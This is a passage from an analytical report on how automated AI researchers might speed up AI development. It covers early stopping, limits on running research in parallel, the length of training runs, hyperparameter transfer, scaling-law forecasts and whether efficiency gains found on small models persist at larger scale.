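A developer can also shorten the runs themselves, without extra hardware, by early stopping, which means ending a run as soon as its result is clear enough to act on. The simplest case is a run whose loss is so high that it has no realistic chance of catching up.

Successive halving turns this into a procedure for comparing many candidate settings. The developer trains them all briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. For example, 16 candidates might each train for a sixteenth of a full run, the best eight continue to an eighth, the best four to a quarter, the best two to a half, and the best one to the end. This uses as much compute as three full runs instead of 16. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes a more general version, in which the developer chooses what share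 to drop at each pause and ranks the candidates by their predicted performance.

How much time this saves depends on how scarce chips are. A developer with enough chips for four runs at once would need four times the length of a full run to train all 16 candidates to completion, but only 1.25 times that length with successive halving. A developer with enough chips to run all 16 at once saves no time, because the winner still trains from start to finish.

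To shorten the critical path further, the developer has to predict which run will win and act before it ends. The run that is ahead partway through does not always finish best. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) uses the fact that, under the right training conditions, the loss curves of small and large models nearly coincide once rescaled. A researcher can match the first part of a large run to the complete curve of a small one and read off the likely final loss. In tests on models with 1.7 billion and 3.3 billion weights, 10–30% of training was enough for this method to pick a setting almost as good as the best one.

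If researchers could judge every run in the twelve-experiment program that early, the program would take 8 to 20 days instead of 62, with no extra chips. This is a favorable case because the tests compared values of a single hyperparameter. A new optimizer or model design may change the shape of the curve, making old curves a poor guide to how the run will end.

Automated search loops already stop runs early. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language model that checked each run every 15 minutes ended 62.1% of runs before completion, saving an estimated 40–60% of the computing. Such rules may discard methods that start slowly but finish well. A more lenient rule would discard fewer of these methods but save less computing.

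### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Speculation and early stopping deal with a single chain of experiments. A developer with millions of automated researchers also has to divide the work among them. The usual growth models account for some duplicated work through the exponent λ, but they set no limit on how fast research could go with enough researchers. If λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses, then leaving compute aside, making research 1,000 times faster would take 100,000 times as many researchers.

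In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. But with better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes in parallel.

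He therefore adds a second quantity to the standard model:

useful research input = the smaller of (raw research input, parallelization technology)

Raw research input is the labor and other resources available for research. Parallelization technology is anything that lets researchers divide work, carry it out together and recombine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If a developer's methods can keep at most 10,000 automated researchers usefully busy, adding a million more contributes nothing until the methods improve.

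What happens after full automation depends on how fast parallelization technology advances. If it keeps pace with the growing research input, the usual models hold. If it grows more slowly than research input but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

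Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, the second shortage would hardly show up in historical data, even if it became severe once researchers were plentiful. This weakens one of the main arguments for an explosion, which infers from past growth that algorithms improve faster than research input grows. In his model, this condition is still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but no longer sufficient.

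He gives two reasons why AI research cannot be perfectly parallel. The first is that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. More compute allows more streams of experiments to run side by side, but only technological advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each stream. The second is that researchers have to coordinate so that their plans do not overlap and they learn from one another's results.

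Automated researchers may coordinate much more easily than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs without years of training. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

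Reorganization is more likely to fix poor coordination than to shorten a chain of experiments that must wait for one another. Automated researchers could test new ways of dividing work on problems that need few chips, and use the best ones immediately. Early stopping and good guesses reduce the time spent waiting on experiments, but a developer that wants a finished model cannot stop its training run 20% of the way through.

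Trammell's model has no estimated numbers, and he says researchers have barely studied the key quantity. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT (a small open-source language model) train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much better coordination tools change that size.

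Progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, so 1,000 agents may make less progress per agent than 100 simply because they have reached harder problems. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same milestone would help to separate the two effects, since both groups would have solved problems of roughly the same difficulty.

The closest published results are mixed. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single team of 100 agents did worse than one of 64 on all four tasks tested. In *Agensh* (2026), however, 1,024 agents still beat 128 on a software task with the same six-hour limit. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of research agents, and the formula approaches a perfect score as the number of agents grows, however little time they have. That property comes from the choice of formula, and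 a close fit to the team sizes tested is no evidence that it holds for much larger teams.

### How long a full training run takes

The longest single wait is usually the full training run. Current runs can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated from 38 leading language models that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

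Training runs have grown longer even though the hardware is far more powerful. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), one Microsoft data center in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of that size in the same period. Developers have used the extra capacity for larger models and more experiments rather than to finish their biggest runs sooner, so the length of a run is partly their choice.

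There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate *g*, and the model has to be ready by time *T*. A run that starts at time *S* delivers effective compute in proportion to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is largest when the run lasts 1/*g*. Epoch AI first calculated this for hardware progress alone, with *g* at 0.281 a year, and got about 3.6 years. The newer estimate adds algorithmic progress. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute per dollar, *g* is about 1.4, and the best run length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027.

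The same formula implies that faster research should shorten training runs. If the rate of algorithmic progress rose tenfold, *g* would be about 11.3 and the best run length would fall to 32 days. A run that started later with better methods would outperform any longer run. This supports Eth and Davidson's point that today's long runs are a compromise, and that developers would choose a different one if their models went out of date faster.

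### Retraining and successive generations

Training time can limit how quickly automated researchers speed up AI research, because each smarter generation must finish training before it can help develop the next. If each generation needs a three-month training run that cannot start until the previous generation is ready, there can be at most four generations a year, however good the ideas are.

Eth and Davidson propose spending part of each efficiency gain on speed. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could make the run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. When each run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, the total time for any number of runs stays below

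length of the first run ÷ (1 − k)

With a first run of two months, that comes to 20 months if *k* is 0.9 and eight months if *k* is 0.75. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, as long as progress can keep accelerating while part of each gain goes into shortening the runs.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining delays the acceleration of progress. His rough median is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining it has to double six times, because one doubling goes into halving the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is much larger if progress would otherwise be explosive, because needing two doublings instead of one is a serious slowdown.

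His simulation of a more sudden start gives longer delays. In one version, software improves without limit after 5 months without retraining. With retraining, this takes 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. The 20% estimate assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as research sped up, whereas the simulation begins with fast research and a long run. A developer that expects automation could therefore reduce the delay by shortening its runs beforehand, though its models would be less capable in the meantime.

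All these estimates assume that a more efficient method can also be faster. Forethought warns that retraining could cause much more delay if developers cannot parallelize training enough. Halving the number of updates a model needs to learn from halves the length of the run, but halving the arithmetic in each update may save less time, because the chips still have to exchange their results before the next update.

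The later and more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* does not settle this. Adding retraining barely changes its results: the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without. But the model assumes that training time halves whenever the speed of software progress doubles. It shows that shortening runs would slow progress only slightly if developers could keep doing it, and provides no evidence that they could.

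Developers can also avoid some of the wait by improving a model they already have, through further training, better tools or better prompts. Chan and colleagues list improving the same model repeatedly as a possible way around long runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go. Fine-tuning has traditionally been much shorter than the main training phase, though Eth and Davidson noted in 2025 that it was getting longer as developers relied on it more for new capabilities.

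## Using small training runs to plan large ones

Early stopping and speculation save time on large experiments, but developers save more by running small experiments instead. Researchers already have two standard ways of doing this. With hyperparameter transfer, they find good settings on a small model and use a known rule to apply them to a large one. With scaling laws, they fit a formula to the results of small runs and use it to predict the result of a larger one. Researchers developed both methods because they could not afford many large runs.

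### Why the best learning rate changes with width

A model's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. In a model of width *n*, each output of a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) is a weighted sum of *n* inputs. The weights are random at first, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of *n*. Developers offset this growth by giving wider layers smaller starting weights.

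Training updates do not cancel in the same way, because they all push toward a lower loss. Adam, a widely used optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, however large or small the error was. One step can therefore change each output of a hidden layer by about

*n* × learning rate × typical input

With a learning rate of 0.001 and inputs of about 1, the outputs change by 0.26 at width 256 and by 8.2 at width 8,192. Since the outputs start at about 1, the first change is a modest correction, but the second overwhelms what the layer was computing. To keep the change at 0.26 when the width grows by a factor of 32, the hidden-layer learning rate has to shrink by the same factor, to 0.001 ÷ 32, or about 0.00003.

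Dividing the learning rate by 32 throughout the model would mean that the input layer hardly learned. In a language model, that layer looks up a list of numbers for each word and does not sum over the width, so its updates do not grow with width. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that very wide models trained with a single learning rate did worse than they should have, even at the best such rate.

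Their remedy, the maximal update parametrization (μP), uses a separate rule for each kind of layer. Under Adam, the learning rates of the hidden and output layers fall in inverse proportion to width, while the input layer's rate stays the same. The output layer also starts with smaller weights than usual. In a test on small image classifiers with a simpler optimizer, the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192 under ordinary settings but stayed in place under μP.

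### Tuning GPT-3 on a much smaller model

Yang and Hu's team tried the method on a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They searched for good settings on a model with about 40 million weights, made by shrinking the width from 4,096 to 256. The search used 7% as much compute as the full training run. With those settings, the large model beat the published GPT-3 of the same size on most of the benchmarks the team highlighted and roughly matched a published GPT-3 twice as big.

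The comparison was imperfect because numerical problems forced the team to train their model at a higher precision than the original, and their rerun of the original settings used a different form of attention by mistake. A test on BERT, an earlier language model, gives a better idea of the savings. Trying 256 combinations of settings on a small model took about as much compute as training the largest BERT once. When the team copied settings from the small model without μP, training failed.

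For models as large as GPT-3, searching for hyperparameters at full size was too expensive. Hyperparameter transfer therefore replaced much guesswork, and part of its benefit was better models rather than saved compute.

It is still not clear why the method works so well. The small model has to be large enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, even though the large model still performs better. Yang and colleagues found that the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does, and left the reason as an open question. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer across width came only this year, for a simple linear network.

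Large models also seem to be easier to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with randomly chosen settings and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. They suspect many different transfer rules work reasonably well because a slightly wrong setting does less damage to a large model.

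### Longer runs, new optimizers and other kinds of model

Besides using a wider model, a large run usually has more layers, processes more text per update and lasts longer than a small one. In the original μP experiments, settings transferred between models of different depths for only one arrangement of layers, and settings meant to prevent overfitting did not transfer.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) combined rules for adjusting training settings as model size, batch size and training length change, in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*. In their experiments, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, so a run 16 times as long needed about a quarter of the rate. When each update used four times as much text, the rate had to double. With these adjustments, they could tune a model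 with 50 million weights and apply the settings to one with 1.3 billion, trained with more than 400 times the compute.

They used the method to give each type of component its own settings, which would take too much compute to tune at full size. With a single shared set of settings, the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss, and the large model needed about 1.3 times as much. They could not tell whether the gain was smaller on the large model because the settings transferred imperfectly or because such tuning matters less for larger models.

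Their tests covered one kind of model, one dataset and one schedule for lowering the learning rate during a run. Using only one schedule may matter, because when they compared 4,842 schedules at five training lengths, the best one for a short run was never the beginning of the best one for a longer run. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds that, according to recent research, μP helps mostly early in training, and that longer runs also need changes to weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large.

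A new optimizer needs its own rules for adjusting the learning rate as models grow. Muon, which processes the updates to a whole layer together, has become a popular alternative to Adam, but researchers disagree about how its learning rate should change with width. For square layers, one rule keeps the rate the same at every width, while another, from large industrial runs, implies dividing it by the square root of the factor by which width grows. When width grows from 256 to 8,192, the resulting rates differ by a factor of 5.7. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that only the first rule worked in its tests. It suggests that the industrial rule may still do well in practice because developers increase depth, batch size and training length along with width. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix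 Operator Norms I* (2026) calls the question "unsettled".

Adding layers makes transfer harder still. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports that a rule modeled on an earlier extension of μP to deeper networks failed to keep Muon's best learning rate constant as depth grew. But *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) reports that holding the overall size of the weights fixed let Muon's learning rate transfer across width, depth and training length.

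The results are more encouraging for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each word. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that learning rates tuned on narrow models broadly carried over to wider ones, though the best rate rose slightly with width.

An automated researcher that invents an optimizer would therefore also have to invent its transfer rule. Deriving the rule takes mathematics and many small runs, which suits a company with plentiful labor. Checking the rule takes at least a few larger runs, because the wrong rule could set the learning rate badly at full size and make a good optimizer look worse than its rivals.

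### Fitting a scaling law

Good settings do not reveal how well the large model will turn out. For that, developers use a scaling law, whose simplest form is

L = E + A × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, A sets the height of the curve, and b determines how quickly the loss falls. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute removes 11% of the loss above E, and a thousand times removes 29%.

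To fit the formula, researchers choose several small compute budgets, train models of different sizes with each, and keep the lowest loss for each budget. They then look for the values of E, A and b that bring the curve closest to those points. For any given E, this amounts to drawing a straight line, because

ln(L − E) = ln A − b × ln C

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Marin, an open research project, has since tested the method more publicly with a series of models called Delphi, registering its forecast for the largest one in advance. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used one three-hundredth of the compute. If b is 0.05 and half of the loss is irreducible, that error is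 equivalent to about 8% of the compute, which is small enough for many useful improvements to be detectable.

The error depends heavily on the extrapolation method. According to *Meta Models* (2026), Marin's forecasts for the seven largest Delphi runs were off by 0.018 on average, against 0.149 for the standard Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for model size and amount of data. The same paper reduced the error to 0.009 by using a machine-learning model to correct the Chinchilla formula's predictions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which had about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's error on another set of expensive runs. Marin's forecasts are the stronger evidence because they were made in advance, as a developer's must be, whereas researchers comparing methods on finished runs can check the answers.

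### How a small error in the exponent grows

Suppose the fitted curve is exactly right at the largest of the small runs, but its b is 0.045 when the true value is 0.05. The next run will use a thousand times the compute. The loss above E will actually fall to 1000^(−0.05), or 70.8%, of its present level. The fitted curve predicts 73.3%, which overestimates this excess by 3.5%.

This sounds harmless, but at b = 0.05, lowering the loss above E by that much takes twice the compute. In general, the error in terms of compute is

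(large compute ÷ small compute)^(error in b ÷ b)

which here is 1000^0.1, or 2.0. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, all with a true b of 0.05:

| Extrapolation in compute | Error of 0.001 in b | Error of 0.005 in b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 100 times | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 times | 1.15 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 times | 1.20 | 2.5 |

Researchers could not detect an optimizer's compute multiplier of 1.25 with an error of 2.0. When comparing two methods, they can cancel some of the error by using the same model sizes and formula for both, but random variation between runs affects each fit separately.

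The field has already made one expensive mistake in using small runs to plan large ones. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling laws that developers with more compute should enlarge their models much faster than their datasets. Developers followed this advice and trained large models on too little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and dataset should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as how each team counted weights and how carefully it tuned its small models.

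Lourie and colleagues think poor tuning explains much of the bad reputation of small experiments. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one chip. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not recover a reliable law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a model about eight times larger than any in the fit. Predictions for even larger models were unreliable, because laws fitted to separate samples of small runs agreed near the data but increasingly disagreed beyond it, mostly because each sample gave a different value for E.

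They tested their approach on whether the layers that keep a model's internal values in a normal range should go before or after its main operations, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained 1,535 models, which by their figures used less compute than five runs at a billion weights. Placing the layers before the main operations made models easier to tune and gave a lower loss over the tested sizes, which matches current practice. But when they gave each design its own E, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed, predicting a lower loss for the other design at larger sizes. They had to decide which comparison to trust, and they already knew the accepted answer. An automated researcher testing a new design would have to make the same decision without an accepted answer to check against.

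### Predicting benchmark scores

Loss is often enough for choosing between training methods. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. Loss is less useful for predicting whether a developer's next model will be able to solve a certain kind of problem. Small models tend to fail hard benchmarks completely, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improve reliably with scale.

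van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way around the zeros. They gave the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution, and varied how much of the solution they showed. With enough help, even a small model solved some problems. Leaving aside adjustments for very low and very high scores, their formula is

score = σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where H is the amount of help and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More help has the same kind of effect as more compute, so the small models' scores with hints reveal the slope of the curve. Setting H to zero then gives the large model's score without help.

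The team tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. The largest Delphi model was trained with a thousand times as much compute and solved 25.9% of the problems. An ordinary scaling law predicted a score 13 percentage points too low, and adding models trained with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute only reduced the error to 12 points. The best version of the hinted law came within 3 points. In that version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the small model's choice of words.

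Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs correct solutions, so it only works for tasks that somebody or something can already do. The team expects it to work for long tasks carried out by AI agents but has not tested that.

A developer can also learn the shape of the curves from past models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of public models to predict how scores would change later in training. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve.

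### Choosing training data

Changing the training data breaks the link between loss and capability, so researchers have to compare datasets by benchmark scores. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. They compared the datasets in pairs and measured how often the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one.

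Training a 150-million-weight model on each of two datasets correctly predicted which dataset would be better for the largest models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small run used roughly 2% as much compute as a run of the largest models. None of the eight kinds of scaling law tested, each fitted to models of several sizes, made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one small size. Measuring the probability a model gave to the right answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, helped a great deal on some tasks. On several benchmarks, this measure predicted the better dataset more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the largest models' compute.

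The remaining 20% may matter less than it seems, since small models are most likely to confuse datasets of nearly equal quality. However, these results extend only to models with a billion weights, and they depend on the settings of the small runs. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a minor change in the learning rate could reverse a small model's ranking of two datasets. A simplified analysis in the same paper suggests that rankings are most reliable at very low learning rates, where the details of the training process have less effect.

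Mixing datasets multiplies the number of options. A formula can predict the results of training on mixtures that nobody has tried, but as *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out, each mixture used to fit the formula needs its own training run.

### Predicting reinforcement learning

After the main training phase, developers are using more and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this phase in its o3 model as in o1. Small runs are a less reliable guide to the results of reinforcement learning than to the loss in the main phase.

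Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solved as training went on:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The team developed a training recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion weights. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the rest.

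The ceiling is useful because the method that leads early may not end up best. Small batches of problems did better than large ones at first and then fell behind. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This is a clear improvement, since three repeats of the same recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of one another. Changes that move the ceiling by less than that would be hard to detect.

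But this was a twofold extrapolation within a single run, while the one for Delphi's loss was 300-fold. It could let a developer skip the second half of an experiment. The whole study used more than 400,000 chip-hours, over four times as much as its longest run, though much of that went into finding a good recipe.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also extended runs to nearly twice the compute used for the fit. Predictions were accurate for mathematics, which the models had trained on, but less reliable for coding and planning. An S-shaped curve and a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute fitted the early results almost equally well. Later, a model trained on mathematics alone followed the line more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code leveled off. Early results may therefore not show whether performance will soon level off.

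*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute and reported evidence against the idea that every reinforcement-learning task has a scaling law. A developer that trains its models on many kinds of task would need larger runs to find out which ones are predictable.

### The runs that remain

Hyperparameter transfer can replace tuning at full size when a tested rule exists for the optimizer and the model design. Scaling laws can replace a full-size comparison between two methods if the gap between them is larger than the error in the forecast. Developers still have to do the training runs that establish the rule or the formula. Marin's forecast used only one three-hundredth of the compute of the final run, but a new method needs a new series of small runs. Forecasts for a thousand candidates at that rate would take 3.3 times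 as much compute as the final run.

Automated researchers could screen most candidates on still smaller models, though they would then miss methods that work only in larger ones. They could also do the patient work that small experiments require. Few human teams would tune and examine 1,535 models to decide where one kind of layer should go. Any resulting improvement in extrapolation would raise the factor *x* in Whitfill and Wu's model.

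Scaling laws have been available since 2020, but developers still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Lourie and colleagues infer from this that small experiments have not yet been as useful as expected, mainly because researchers tuned them badly. Developers may instead have used the savings to test more ideas. If so, better forecasts would speed up progress without reducing the demand for chips.

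Developers can use a scaling law to predict a model's loss months in advance, but they still have to do the final training run to get its weights.

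## Whether improvements found at small scale hold at large scale

Researchers test a new method on small models to learn how much compute it will save on a large one. This works only if the compute multiplier stays the same or changes predictably as models grow.

### Constant, growing and shrinking gains

In the scaling law L = E + A × C^(−b), a method that lowers A but leaves b alone has a constant multiplier. A method that raises b makes the loss fall faster as compute increases, so its multiplier grows. If E stays the same, the multiplier is proportional to

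C^(new b ÷ old b − 1)

where C is the compute that the new method uses. Raising b from 0.05 to 0.06 makes the multiplier proportional to C^0.2, and lowering b makes it shrink with scale. The table gives the multipliers of three imaginary methods. The first is always 1.4, the second is (C ÷ 10¹⁹)^0.2, and the third is 1.4 × (C ÷ 10¹⁹)^(−0.1).

| Training compute (operations) | Constant | Growing | Shrinking |
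|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.4 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.4 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10²¹ | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 10 | 0.44 |

A researcher who tested both methods only at 10¹⁹ operations would reject the one whose benefit grows with scale, because it makes no difference at that size. She would accept the one whose benefit shrinks, even though it more than doubles the compute needed at 10²⁴ operations.

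Tests at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ would distinguish the methods. The growing method does worse in the first two tests and ties in the third, but it improves steadily, and a straight line through the three results on logarithmic axes reaches 10 at 10²⁴. If each measurement is uncertain by about 10%, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, so the method would still clearly be worth using. The three runs together take about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the large one. But the line may bend in the five untested orders of magnitude.

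### How much past progress depended on scale

Estimates of algorithmic progress have usually assumed that gains are the same at every scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to published models and found that training became roughly 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They also tried versions in which the formula's scaling exponents improved over time, which would make the gains depend on scale, and judged that effect negligible.

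Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They trained models with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. At the smallest scale, the Transformer with all its later refinements had a multiplier of 7.9 over the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the multiplier was 29. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the multiplier grows roughly as C^0.39.

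The total gain, extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, is 3,360-fold. The switch to the Transformer and the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the value of both changes grows with compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same decade of progress may have produced only about a 20-fold gain.

The estimated total of 3,360 is very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. Researchers have also put far less effort into scaling LSTMs than Transformers, so better tuning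 of LSTMs might narrow the gap between them.

Even the gains that Gundlach and colleagues call constant may vary with scale. They treat an early-style Transformer's exponent of 0.089 as practically equal to the modern version's 0.093, but over five orders of magnitude, that difference would raise the multiplier by a factor of about 1.7. They also assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies in which this gain grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. One estimate is sevenfold at 10²² operations, and the other is 20-fold at 10²⁰.

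Data is another large source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Better data had a multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes. This is compatible with Gundlach's results, because the Transformer was already standard in 2019 and later refinements add little in small models. But the data gains may shrink with scale. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs, but it does less harm to a large one. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model has to be trained on it many times. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

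When efficiency gains grow with scale, the historical rate of progress is a poor guide to what a fixed stock of chips would allow. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same methods. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers.

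However, a method that needs large compute to be useful may not need it to be discovered. A developer that can already carry out runs of 10²⁴ operations would get the full tenfold gain from the growing method in the table. With a fixed stock of chips, it would miss only the further rise to 16 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute would also make such methods harder to discover, but their own experiments suggest that they need not. Their final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, an Nvidia model from 2017, and already showed the Transformer's growing advantage clearly. But they already knew which design had won. The Transformer was also ahead at every size they fitted, and a researcher would find it harder to persist with a design that started out behind.

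### Optimizers whose advantage seemed to shrink

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers have used, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had claimed that several of these alternatives made training twice as fast. Much of the claimed speedup came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW, since changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast.

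To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped. They did this on models with up to about half a billion weights, then extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. The best alternatives, including Muon, had a multiplier of up to 1.4 over AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 on models with 1.2 billion. From fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

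*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* reached a different conclusion on models of similar size. The team tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million weights, then used rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Muon and two related optimizers kept a multiplier of about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion weights. When the team instead adjusted Muon's settings by a rule suited to AdamW, its multiplier fell below 1.1 on the largest model. Slightly wrong settings can eliminate the whole gain because it takes a lot of compute to reduce loss by even a tiny amount.

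The second result is probably the better guide to what Muon can do. The team doubled and halved each optimizer's settings, including AdamW's, on larger models and found no improvement. Wen and colleagues report a full search at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW, so their extrapolated settings for Muon may have been further from the best ones. But neither team tested a model with 7 billion weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has trained a model with a trillion weights using a variant of Muon, which shows that the method works at that size but not how much compute it saves.

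Other work mostly supports a constant gain. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) extracted exponents between 0.049 and 0.051 from the hyperparameter-transfer results, with no clear difference between optimizers. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that fitting a separate law to each optimizer gave unreliable results, and that a formula with shared exponents was much more stable. This stability is a good reason to use the shared formula for planning, but it is weak evidence that the exponents are equal, because the formula assumes they are. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) measured an exponent of about 0.31 for one optimizer and 0.12 for ordinary gradient descent in a much simpler kind of model, but leaves open whether anything similar happens in large language models.

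### A growing gain found with small runs

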